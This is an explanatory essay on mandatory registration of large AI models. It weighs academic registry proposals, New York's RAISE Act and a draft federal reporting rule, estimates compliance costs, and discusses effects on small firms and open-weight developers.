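# Objections to mandatory registration of large AI models, and the replies

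## What a registration law requires and what its critics object to

Mandatory registration of large AI models requires the companies building the most powerful AI systems to file specified information about themselves or their models with a government body. A legal scholar, a former California judge and a technology publisher proposed national registers of this kind in July 2023. New York has since enacted a narrower version, and the largest developers must file by 1 January 2027.

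Supporters present registration as the minimum a government can require, since officials cannot regulate models they do not know about. Some critics call it burdensome, others call it ineffective, and others see it as a first step toward stricter rules. Who is right depends largely on the particular bill, because laws called "registration" can impose quite different duties.

### Registration, disclosure and licensing

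Registration is a legal duty to file specified information with a government body. The body records the information in a database, called the register, but does not decide whether the activity may go ahead. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of plants that handle food for American consumers, which must give the Food and Drug Administration their name, address, food categories and contact details.

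Disclosure means publishing information for customers, researchers or the public, as a cereal maker does by printing the ingredients on the box. Licensing makes an activity unlawful until a government body has reviewed it and given permission, which the body can refuse or withdraw. For example, a law graduate who gives paid legal advice before the licensing authority has admitted her breaks the law, even if her advice is good.

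Statutes do not use these terms consistently. American law requires makers of pesticides to "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency evaluates each product before it can go on sale, so the scheme is really licensing. One law can also require both. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, anyone who makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it, and McKernon and colleagues note that substances of high concern also need special authorisation. New York confusingly calls a document that developers file with a state office a "disclosure statement". A reader can therefore identify the kind of scheme a bill creates more reliably from what the official who receives the form may do with it than from the bill's label.

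### Training compute and open-weight models

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets these numbers by running the network on a large amount of text or other data and adjusting them after each batch to improve the network's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

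A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Legislators like it because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before anyone has tested what the model can do. For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens of training data would take about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in New York's law. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations.

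An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer gives up control of the copies, which matters for any register that relies on updating or cancelling entries. Open weights also do not by themselves give a government the information a register would collect. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the makers of many "open" models, including Meta's Llama family, keep their training methods and data sources hidden.

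### Three designs for a register of models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made the first full proposal. This short commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that Cuéllar then led, objected that policymakers knew about generative AI only what companies had chosen to tell them. It proposed that developers describe the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of each model above a threshold in a confidential filing, without handing over the model itself or the data files. It set the threshold "near and slightly above" the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and suggested that the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry.

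Hadfield and colleagues wanted registration to be confidential to protect trade secrets, whereas the draft of the EU's AI Act at that time would have made developers enter details of such models in a public database. They also wanted registration to carry no other substantive requirements, at least at first.

A ban on use gives the design its force. Governments would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, and the ban would bind companies, individuals and public bodies that buy those services. Developers who filed inadequate or deceptive information would face substantial penalties, including, at a minimum, deregistration (removal from the register). Given the ban on use, deregistration would shut a model out of the lawful market. Hadfield and colleagues also argue that registration would separate scrupulous developers from those with something to hide. This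 depends on buyers, because the register lists only the firms that complied, and an evader is exposed when a customer asks for proof of registration and gets none.

McKernon and colleagues developed the idea in a long report in September 2024. Developers would file before public deployment and confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The threshold would be high enough to exclude every model already on the market but low enough to include the next generation. A developer of several related models could maintain full information for only the most capable ones. The report rejects licensing requirements and mandatory standards outright, and asks mainly for information that developers already have.

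It does ask for a lot of it. Against the four items of 2023, the 2024 list has eleven:

- basic information on the developing organisation
- whether the model is open-source
- its size in parameters
- the compute spent on training, retraining and post-training
- the amount, type and provenance of the training data
- a high-level description of the architecture
- general information on the hardware
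- the security protecting the model's key components
- the method and results of any evaluations
- the model's functions
- the developer's monitoring after deployment

McKernon and colleagues call this minimal, and a large laboratory would probably have most of it in some form, though it is less clear that a smaller one would. To enforce registration, they would require third parties to verify that a model is on the register before using it, and would set fines as a percentage of the developer's annual turnover.

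Hadfield's article, forthcoming in the journal *PNAS*, restates the case in more theoretical terms. She borrows the word "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott, who applied it to the maps, surnames and land records that states used to identify the people they governed and taxed. On this view, the compute threshold marks the point at which government can no longer keep track of the technology, and isn't meant to show where danger begins. This answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, but only while the register is used solely to inform. The objection applies again once officials attach consequences to an entry.

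Hadfield's article would require a developer to register a frontier model in any country where it seeks to deploy it. The developer would disclose, only to the government, the model's compute, quantity of data and number of parameters; the nature and sources of the data; the tests it has run on the model's behaviour and safety; and what it knows of the model's capabilities and risks. The proposal does not require any particular test or set a minimum standard. It also gives no compute threshold or filing deadline, so legislators would have to set both.

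Hadfield would penalize commercial buyers of AI that fail to check that a model is registered, much as the United States penalizes employers that fail to check that a recruit may lawfully work there. Because every buyer would have to check, suspending a registration would work as an "off-switch". In her example, a developer reports a dangerous capability that its competitors have not yet looked for. Officials could suspend registrations, and customers would have to stop using the models. For this to happen quickly, a buyer's software might have to check a model's status each time it sent the model a request. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty to check should apply to a business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it only for internal processes.

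The power to halt a model's use after release is hard to fit within the definition of registration, because it is one of a licensing authority's two powers. The official lacks only the other, the power to block a release. The 2023 design has a milder version, in which deregistration is a penalty for a bad filing, while suspension in the 2026 article is a response to a dangerous model.

The three texts are more like successive drafts of one proposal than three independent findings. Hadfield is an author of all three and, according to the Carnegie commentary, had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018. Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the 2024 report. All three texts also tie the duty to register to deployment or use by customers, so a model that a company trained and kept for its own research might never be registered.

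### New York's register of developers

New York has created a registration regime specific to AI, so Hadfield's statement that the United States has none is out of date. Hadfield also notes that China has such regimes for algorithms and chatbots. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state opened its registration portal on 10 November, which left developers just over seven weeks before the deadline of 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services, is in charge. Hochul announced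 the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

New York's RAISE Act uses three terms to define its coverage. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, this count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A foundation model, as described in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a range of tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar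 year. The Act also covers companies headquartered elsewhere if any part of a frontier model's development, deployment or operation takes place in New York, but it exempts qualifying academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

Only large frontier developers must register. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations would have to file incident reports with the state and publish a transparency report, but would not have to register. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue that trained a model using 10^25 operations would have no obligations under the Act. The $500 million revenue threshold applies only to registration, though press accounts such as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describe it as applying to the whole law.

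Section 1428 of the General Business Law creates the register. As it stands in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, in whole or in part, without a current statement on file and payment of its share of the office's costs. The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
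- its principal place of business and each office in New York
- its owners: for a privately held company, everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, plus those who held such a stake in the past five years; for a publicly traded one, only holders of 50 per cent or more
- three named contacts, the first of whom answers inquiries from government

The developer renews the statement every two years, or earlier if the frontier model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. DIGIT publishes the list of developers that have filed but withholds the contact details.

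New York registers developers, whereas Hadfield and her co-authors want to register models. Nothing on the statutory list concerns parameters, compute, training data or test results. A company could release five new models in two years without updating its entry, provided its owners, offices and contacts stayed the same. However, the section also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". Officials could use those words to ask for details of models without new legislation, although a developer might well dispute how much the wording allows.

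New York's law is broader than the academic designs in that it applies to developing and operating a model as well as deploying it. A large company that trains a frontier model in the state must therefore file even if it never releases the model. The law is narrower in that section 1428 puts no duty on buyers. Customers can look up a developer's name on the published list, but the list has no entries for particular models.

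Information about the models reaches the state and the public through other parts of the Act. The table lists the duties as National Law Review and Infobae describe them.

| Document | Who owes it | Where it goes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement (the register entry) | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | By 1 January 2027, then on renewal |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless the office agrees another schedule |
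| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Developer's website | Review at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | DIGIT | Within 72 hours |
| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Police or another competent authority | Within 24 hours |

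Under the definitions above, the framework and the transparency report are disclosure, the rest are filings with government, and none is a licence. Section 1428 makes it unlawful to operate without a current statement and sets a daily fine for failing to file, but it gives DIGIT no power to reject a complete statement.

The duty to file falls on a "large frontier developer" with a "frontier model", while the penalty clause applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model". If the difference is intentional, it might expose smaller firms to a fine for not making a filing that they aren't required to make. More likely it is a drafting error.

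### The objections

Much of what critics of registration say is about AI regulation in general or other duties in the same statute, so applying it to registration takes some care.

Hochul herself objected to the burden in a December 2025 memorandum, which faulted the original bill for "broad compliance obligations" imposed "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to Hadfield, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, believes regulation will throttle innovation for no good reason. The Trump administration prefers a single federal law to a patchwork of state ones, and Mondaq describes New York's Act as in tension with that aim.

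Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way criticizes the threshold in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026). He accepts training compute as a workable proxy for the frontier but argues that definitions must change with the technology and take account of capability. In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a lawyer's assessment of the Act before its amendment, Eden objects that the Act is incomplete because the state has no means of enforcing it against a Chinese developer that has no presence in the United States but whose model New Yorkers can use.

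Others find registration too weak. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) calls for mandatory government vetting of frontier models before release, as with cars and medicines, and a register that only records filings would not satisfy him. Critics on the opposite side fear that registration would make it easier to introduce such a system. Hadfield and colleagues lend this fear some support when they call registration a "foundational step" wherever policymakers later want licences. They also anticipate the objection that registration would expose trade secrets, and propose duties of confidentiality and a registry secured against hackers. They mention but do not resolve the difficulty for open-weight developers, who cannot recall or update the copies that other people hold.

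How much weight any of these objections carries against a given bill depends on its answers to questions such as these:

- Does an entry describe a company, a model or both, and would the release of a new model change it?
- Which act triggers the duty: starting to train, internal use, public release or sale?
- May an official refuse, suspend or cancel an entry, and does the activity become unlawful as a result?
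- Can the agency lengthen the list of required information by rule, and does the bill set any limit?
- What is the threshold, does it count fine-tuning, and who can change it?
- Do small firms, universities and open-weight developers fall inside the definitions, and what would each have to file?
- Must buyers check the register, and does that include someone who downloads the weights and runs the model at home?
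- Who outside the agency can read an entry, and what protects the parts that stay confidential?
- How would the agency find a developer that never filed, or one that filed false information from abroad?
- If a filing reveals something dangerous, what may the government lawfully do the next morning?

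## Estimating what registration costs and who pays

A reader can estimate the burden of a registration bill from its text, before any developer has filed under it. For one developer in one jurisdiction, the yearly cost is roughly:

*(filings per year × staff hours per filing × hourly cost of staff) + outside legal advice + government charges*

The bill gives the number of filings and should also state the government's fee. The staff hours depend on what information the form requires and who in the company has it. National Law Review assigns registration under New York's RAISE Act to a developer's legal, corporate governance and finance staff. It also advises companies to start by writing a memorandum on whether the Act covers them, setting out their models' compute, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York. A company close to the thresholds needs that memorandum even if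 it turns out to be exempt.

### Filing information and producing it

The formula covers only the cost of filing. Producing the information can cost far more. A company can give its address in a minute, but to report whether its model helps novices make biological weapons, it has to pay people to test the model. These tests, called evaluations, may require specialists, computing time and weeks of work.

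A bill's wording usually determines which of these costs it imposes. Requiring developers to report the results of any evaluations they have run imposes a filing cost, while requiring them to conduct evaluations imposes a production cost. Under the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, developers would only have to report the results of tests they had already run. New York's law was initially closer to a duty to test. According to Eden, the version that Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to test each model for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before releasing it.

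The final text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires testing less directly. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it assesses catastrophic risks, and it faces penalties if it does not follow that framework. The cost of evaluations therefore comes from the framework, and developers would save almost nothing on testing if lawmakers repealed only the register.

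An estimate should count only the costs that the law adds. If a set of evaluations costs $2 million, a law requiring them adds $2 million to the costs of a company that would not have run them, and nothing to the costs of one that would have run them anyway. The New York State Senate text includes a finding that the major developers already write and publish safety frameworks voluntarily. If that is right, they would need to do some rewriting and legal checking to comply with the Act, while a newcomer that crosses the Act's threshold would have to write the documents from scratch.

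### The Commerce Department's estimate

The US Department of Commerce estimated the filing cost in September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that AI developers report to it every quarter. President Biden had ordered the department in October 2023 to collect information on "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The Bureau based its authority on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand reports from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence.

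The Bureau argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment would increasingly build on such models, so the government needed to know who was developing them, whether they were reliable and how well their owners guarded them against theft. The scheme was a form of registration, although officials called it reporting, because the Bureau would have recorded the answers without approving or rejecting any model.

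The duty would have applied to any American person or organisation, including a university, that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. It would also have applied to anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and networking faster than 300 gigabits a second. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that the executive order had set the networking threshold at 100 gigabits, so the Bureau's version was somewhat narrower.

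A company would have gone through these steps:

1. It emails the Bureau by the 15th of January, April, July or October, listing the training runs and clusters it plans for the next six months.
2. The Bureau sends questions, and the company answers within 30 days.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company resubmits them within 14 days of being told so.
4. If the Bureau wants something clarified, the company replies within seven days, unless it asks for longer.
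5. Once it has nothing more to report, the company confirms this every quarter until it has done so seven times in a row.

The questions would have covered training activity and the security around it, who owned and held the model's weights, the results of red-team testing (in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave), and anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security. The draft said that questions "may not be limited to" these topics. This matters for estimating the hours because the agency could lengthen the form at will.

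The Bureau estimated the total burden on all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. It believed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. With 15 respondents, the average would be 333 hours a year each, or about two months of one person's work. At an assumed staff cost of $200 an hour, each company would spend about $67,000 a year and the whole industry $1 million.

The Bureau's estimate of 333 hours a year would give a company with something to report every quarter about 42 hours for each document, since it would send four notifications and four sets of answers. That seems low for a first account of a laboratory's security and red-team results, though reasonable for later updates. The Federal Register notice gives no breakdown by task, so nobody can check the estimate more closely. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were ten times too low, because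 each company would then need 3,333 hours a year, which is less than two full-time employees work.

The Bureau also certified that the rule would not significantly affect small firms, so American administrative law did not require a fuller analysis. It reasoned that small firms do not normally have the computing power to cross the threshold, and that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". This was a fair description of 2024, but the argument does not hold in general, because the size standard it used counts a company as small if its revenue is no more than $47 million, and revenue is a poor guide to what an AI company can spend. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a billion dollars from investors would be small by this standard but could still train a model above the threshold, and the draft had no revenue floor that would have exempted it.

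In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects and hinder innovation, and might miss high-performing models. At most 15 companies were above the threshold, all of them well-resourced by the Bureau's account, so the concern about open-source projects and innovation applied more to later years than to the rule's immediate effect. The Bureau expected the number of companies to grow, but added that the department would update the thresholds and that this might limit the growth.

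According to Mayer Brown, companies that did not report would have faced existing penalties of a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, and they would have risked a compulsory demand for the information. The maximum fine is well below the $67,000 estimated above for compliance, so any real deterrent would have come from the prison term and the compulsory demand.

The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and it never took effect. But the Bureau had used its existing powers once, in January 2024, to send a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified.

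### What New York charges its registrants

In New York, the largest cost of registering may be the bill from the state. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act makes large frontier developers pay the operating expenses of administering the Act, "including all direct and indirect costs", in pro rata (proportional) shares. The New York State Senate text sets no amount or cap and does not specify what the shares are proportional to. The Department of Financial Services could divide the expenses equally, by revenue, by number of models or in some other way.

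*Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a report by the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua, puts the state budget for implementing the Act at $10.4 million, to cover computer systems and staff. This gives a sense of scale, though the state may not recover that exact sum from developers, and some of it presumably pays for setting up the office rather than running it. The table assumes that the state recovers the whole amount in one year from ten registrants with combined revenues of $1 trillion.

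| Registrant's annual revenue | Bill under equal shares | Bill under shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $1,040,000 (0.17% of revenue) | $6,240 (0.001%) |
| $50 billion | $1,040,000 (0.002% of revenue) | $520,000 (0.001%) |

The choice of formula changes the smaller company's bill by a factor of more than 160. It also matters more than the cost of paperwork. Suppose a registrant spends 40 staff hours a year on its register entry and 50 on each of the four quarterly summaries of its internal risk assessments, at $200 an hour, and pays outside lawyers $60,000. Its paperwork costs $108,000, about a tenth of what it would owe if the assessment were split equally.

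Large developers also pay for work unrelated to their own entries. The assessment covers the cost of administering the whole Act, including handling incident reports from smaller frontier developers and the public. Smaller developers pay no assessment, so large developers in effect subsidize either them or taxpayers, depending on who one thinks should otherwise have paid.

The cost to registrants is likely to grow. WRFA reported in September 2026 that DIGIT would add more full-time staff in the following weeks and months. Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A proposed second version of the Act would also require independent audits by state-licensed auditors (StateScoop, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). If lawmakers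 wrote such duties into the same article of the General Business Law, registrants would bear the cost of administering them without a separate vote on the fee. Developers would also pay the auditors.

Some spending falls outside the assessment, at least for now. The state's new Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre began with $55 million in donations and capital. The statute leaves open whether the state could later charge registrants for the centre's reviews as an indirect cost.

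A developer cannot save money by staying off the register and accepting the fine, because the office can also collect an amount equal to the assessments the developer owes. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which by itself is less than the equal share in the table.

### The same information in several places

A developer that sells a model in many countries may have to register it in each one. How much work this takes depends on how similar the forms are. If 30 countries adopted Hadfield's 2026 proposal, each with its own form that took 300 hours, a developer deploying a model in all of them would need 9,000 hours. If all 30 accepted the same 300-hour form and each asked for only ten hours of local additions, the developer would need 600. This is why McKernon and colleagues want national registries to follow international standards and work with one another.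 The saving depends on governments agreeing on a form, which no government can achieve alone.

American states already have different rules. According to The Paypers, New York requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days, while Illinois adds an independent compliance audit from the start of 2027. Mondaq concludes that New York has created another unique state standard. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the 2026 amendments may ease some of the difficulty for companies operating in several states, because New York adopted California's revenue-based definition of a large developer. A company can now use one test to decide whether it is a large developer in either state, but it still needs separate procedures for reporting incidents.

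Most of this repetition concerns publishing, incident reports and audits. Counting all of it as a cost of registration would be a mistake, because a company would face the same three sets of deadlines even if New York had no register.

New York's Act reduces repetition in two places by accepting documents written for someone else. A developer can satisfy the transparency report requirement with a system card, the document that many laboratories publish about a new model, if the card contains the required information. The office may also designate federal incident-reporting rules as an adequate substitute for its own, in which case the developer follows the federal rules and sends New York a copy. The register has no such provision, so a developer that had filed identical ownership details with the federal government would have to file them again with New York.

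The Trump administration would end the duplication by removing the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and says the New York and California Acts could be prime targets. Replacing the state laws with a single federal register would give the government much the same information at lower cost. If Congress displaced them without creating a federal register, companies would save the whole expense, but the government would lose the information.

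### Why fixed costs favour incumbents

Reading a statute, appointing contacts and learning to use a portal take about as long at a small company as at a large one. Economists call the expense of such work a fixed cost because it does not rise with a company's sales, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If registration cost every developer $500,000 a year, it would take 10% of revenue at a developer with annual revenue of $5 million, 0.1% at one with $500 million and 0.001% at one with $50 billion.

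Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that some proposals for regulating AI could favour powerful incumbents, reduce competition and concentrate the benefits of AI. Their essay examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and accepts that such rules may serve legitimate aims. The warning carries some weight because Cuéllar, who co-wrote the essay, also helped write the 2023 proposal for a national registry. But it concerns AI regulation in general. The essay's chapter headings link the advantage for incumbents to licensing, while the drawback they give for registration is that it may undermine independent evaluation of models.

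The argument does apply to registration if the cost is large enough to keep a newcomer out. To judge that, the cost should be compared with the cost of training, not with the developer's revenue. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours if each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing alone costs $56 million. A developer with $5 million in revenue can make such a model only with investors' money, and a $500,000 registration cost would add about 0.9% to the computing bill. An investor willing to pay $56 million is unlikely to be put off by another $500,000.

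Registration costs far more relative to training when the threshold is low. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which the Bureau planned to cover in a separate survey. Training at that level takes a thousandth of the computing and would cost about $56,000 on the same assumptions. Registration at $500,000 would cost about nine times as much. University laboratories and young biotechnology companies can afford $56,000, but many could not afford another $500,000. The charge that registration entrenches incumbents is therefore strong against a bill that requires the same form for cheap models, though weak against one that covers only the most expensive.

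A small company has to find staff time for registration as well as money, and a revenue calculation measures only the money. The people who can answer questions about red-team results are usually the people who do the testing. The 333 hours derived from the Bureau's estimate would take up 1.7% of a ten-person safety team's working year and about 8% of a two-person team's.

### What exemptions and existing documents achieve

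Advocates reply that a well-drafted law exempts small companies and asks the rest for documents they already have. New York's floor of $500 million in revenue does the first. It keeps the 10% case above out of the register altogether, because no company with $5 million in revenue has to file unless a larger company controls it. The transparency report that smaller frontier developers must still publish has only seven items:

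- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

A competent product page would contain most of the information required for registration. The Act's larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers.

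The second half of the reply is less convincing. Reusing documents saves money for companies that already have them, and the legislature found that these are the major developers. The allowance for related models that McKernon and colleagues propose likewise helps a laboratory with a dozen such models more than a company with one model. Both measures are sensible ways to reduce the total burden, but they don't narrow the gap between incumbents and newcomers and may widen it slightly. Narrowing it would require an exemption or a shorter form for small firms.

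### Companies just above the line

A revenue exemption shifts the problem to companies just above the floor. On the assumptions used earlier, a New York registrant would pay about $1.15 million a year for paperwork and an equal share of the assessment combined, while a company a dollar below the floor would pay neither. A company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar in revenue would need about $5.7 million in additional sales to cover that, putting its revenue 1.1% above the floor. A business growing as fast as most AI companies hope to would add those sales within a few weeks. Writing and following a safety framework could cost more, but another part of the Act imposes those costs.

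A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028. Section 1428 has no grace period, so the company might need to file before it has finished its 2027 accounts.

Cases involving affiliates are harder. Because affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, a start-up with $20 million in sales must register if a conglomerate controls it. A start-up that takes billions from a large technology company for a minority stake may stay exempt if the investor does not control it. Both outcomes are defensible, since a subsidiary can use its parent's lawyers, but the rule also gives companies a reason to keep an investment just short of control.

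### Whether the floor can fall

New York has already changed its definition of a large developer once. According to Eden, the version signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also counted some cheaper models as frontier models if their developer had trained them on a frontier model's output and spent more than $5 million on computing. Within three months the state had replaced the spending test with the revenue floor, a change that Morrison Foerster finds narrowed the group with additional duties. A start-up that had spent $300 million on training and had $40 million in revenue would have been a large developer under the first definition but is not one under the second.

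That change favoured smaller companies, but the next one might not. Lowering the floor would take another act of the legislature, because the statute fixes it at $500 million and gives DIGIT no express power to alter it. Inflation will still lower the floor in real terms, because the Act does not adjust it for rising prices. At 3% inflation, $500 million would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years.

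DIGIT has more freedom over what registrants must report. The wording of section 1428 is open-ended, and the Act also lets DIGIT consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A company can therefore rely on the present floor for longer than on the present form. A bill could give companies more certainty by capping the hours the form may take, or by requiring the agency to publish a new cost estimate whenever it adds a question.

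### Costs that reach small firms through their customers

An exemption for small developers does not protect small buyers. Suppose a million businesses each spend ten minutes a year on the register check that Hadfield, McKernon and their colleagues want buyers to make. That comes to about 167,000 hours, 33 times the Bureau's estimate for all the developers in its scheme. An automatic check built into the software would save most of this time, so a bill that requires buyers to check the register should state whether the government will provide one and when.

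New York has avoided the problem by placing no such duty on buyers. Some may still check, because a published list of registered developers is an obvious place for a corporate purchasing department to look. Neither an exempt start-up nor a company breaking the law will appear on that list, and a cautious buyer that cannot tell them apart may choose a large developer that is listed. The start-up would then lose business because of a register it had no duty to join. Lawmakers could prevent this cheaply by letting exempt developers register voluntarily without paying the assessment, or by having the agency issue a short confirmation that a developer is exempt.

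## Whether open-weight developers can comply

Some registration schemes depend on abilities that developers give up when they publish a model's weights, so open-weight developers would have trouble complying even if registration were free. They can no longer see who uses copies of the model or switch those copies off, and anyone can alter a copy, rename it and pass it on without telling them.

### Describing controls and having them

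An open-weight developer can comply with a bill that requires it to describe its controls, but may be unable to comply with one that requires it to have them. Under the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, a developer would report how it secures its weights and how it monitors the model after release, including which safety indicators it tracks and what readings trigger a response. An open-weight developer can truthfully answer that the weights are public and that it doesn't monitor other people's copies, which is a complete answer and useful to a government. The developer would also report which licence applies to the model and whether users can obtain the weights, the training data and the source code.

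If officials can reject such an answer or penalize the developer for it, the duty to file becomes a duty to keep control of the model, which nobody can meet after an open release. McKernon and colleagues accept that developers cannot control open models once they are out, and they expect that governments may therefore demand stronger proof of safety beforehand. That demand would go beyond registration. Their form also records whether a version is on the market or recalled. An open-weight developer can take down its own download page but cannot recall a file from other people's computers.

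New York's register is easier to comply with because the statutory list includes nothing about users. Publishing weights counts as deployment, which the New York State Senate text defines as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A developer must renew its statement when the model changes owners, but a download under an open licence probably isn't a change of ownership. The separate duty to report safety incidents starts only when the developer learns enough to believe that one has occurred, so the developer doesn't have to track every copy.

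Volunteer projects may have no company to register. McKernon and colleagues would require every developer of a qualifying model to have a legally recognizable entity, so volunteers would have to incorporate or find a foundation willing to file for them. New York's definition of a "person" includes any "group of persons acting in concert", so a volunteer group can be a frontier developer there without incorporating, although its members would have to work out who files the reports required by the Act. Such a group would almost certainly fall below the revenue floor for registration.

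### A released model, a modified copy and a host

Suppose a laboratory with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory registers the model and publishes the weights. A start-up with $10 million in revenue then fine-tunes the model on two billion tokens of legal documents. This takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, one twenty-thousandth as many as the original training. A cloud company hosts the start-up's version and sells access to law firms.

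Under the Carnegie proposal by Hadfield and colleagues, the laboratory registers the model. The proposal doesn't address fine-tuning. If the start-up's version counts as a new model, it exceeds any size threshold that the original does, because it has as many parameters. The start-up would then have to describe training data and methods that only the laboratory knows. If it counts as the same model, the start-up doesn't have to file anything. The cloud company and the law firms are not allowed to use an unregistered model, so they need to know whether the start-up's version counts as new.

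McKernon and colleagues come closer to an answer by grouping models into families. A developer can add a version to an existing family by reporting its name, and makes a full submission only if the version exceeds the family's most capable member by, for example, 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability. The start-up has added 0.005% to the compute, so it would normally only have to report a name. But the family rules are written for a developer's own later versions and don't specify whether another developer can add one. They also require every member of a family to have the same open-source status, so a start-up that keeps its fine-tuned weights private could not join the laboratory's open-weight family even with the laboratory's consent.

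If the start-up has to make a full submission, it must report compute to within 10% and the number of training tokens to within 5%. The laboratory has already given the government these figures, but in a mostly confidential filing that the start-up cannot read.

Under New York's RAISE Act, whether the start-up is a frontier developer depends on whose computing counts. The Act's count includes any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes this count as cumulative. On the broadest reading, the laboratory's 1.2 × 10^26 operations count towards the start-up's total, making it a frontier developer even though it added very little. However, the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the start-up's own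 6 × 10^21 operations count. This narrower reading seems better, since the broad one would turn anyone who fine-tuned a large open model on a rented machine into a frontier developer.

The narrower reading leaves a gap, though. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), post-training changes could push a model over the threshold of 10^26 operations even if the original run did not. If a laboratory uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 more for reinforcement learning, it has trained a frontier model. If an unconnected company downloads the weights and does the reinforcement learning instead, neither has used 10^26 operations itself. The finished model is the same, but on the narrower reading it has no frontier developer. Cooley notes that New York took the definition almost word for word from California, so the uncertainty exists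 in both states.

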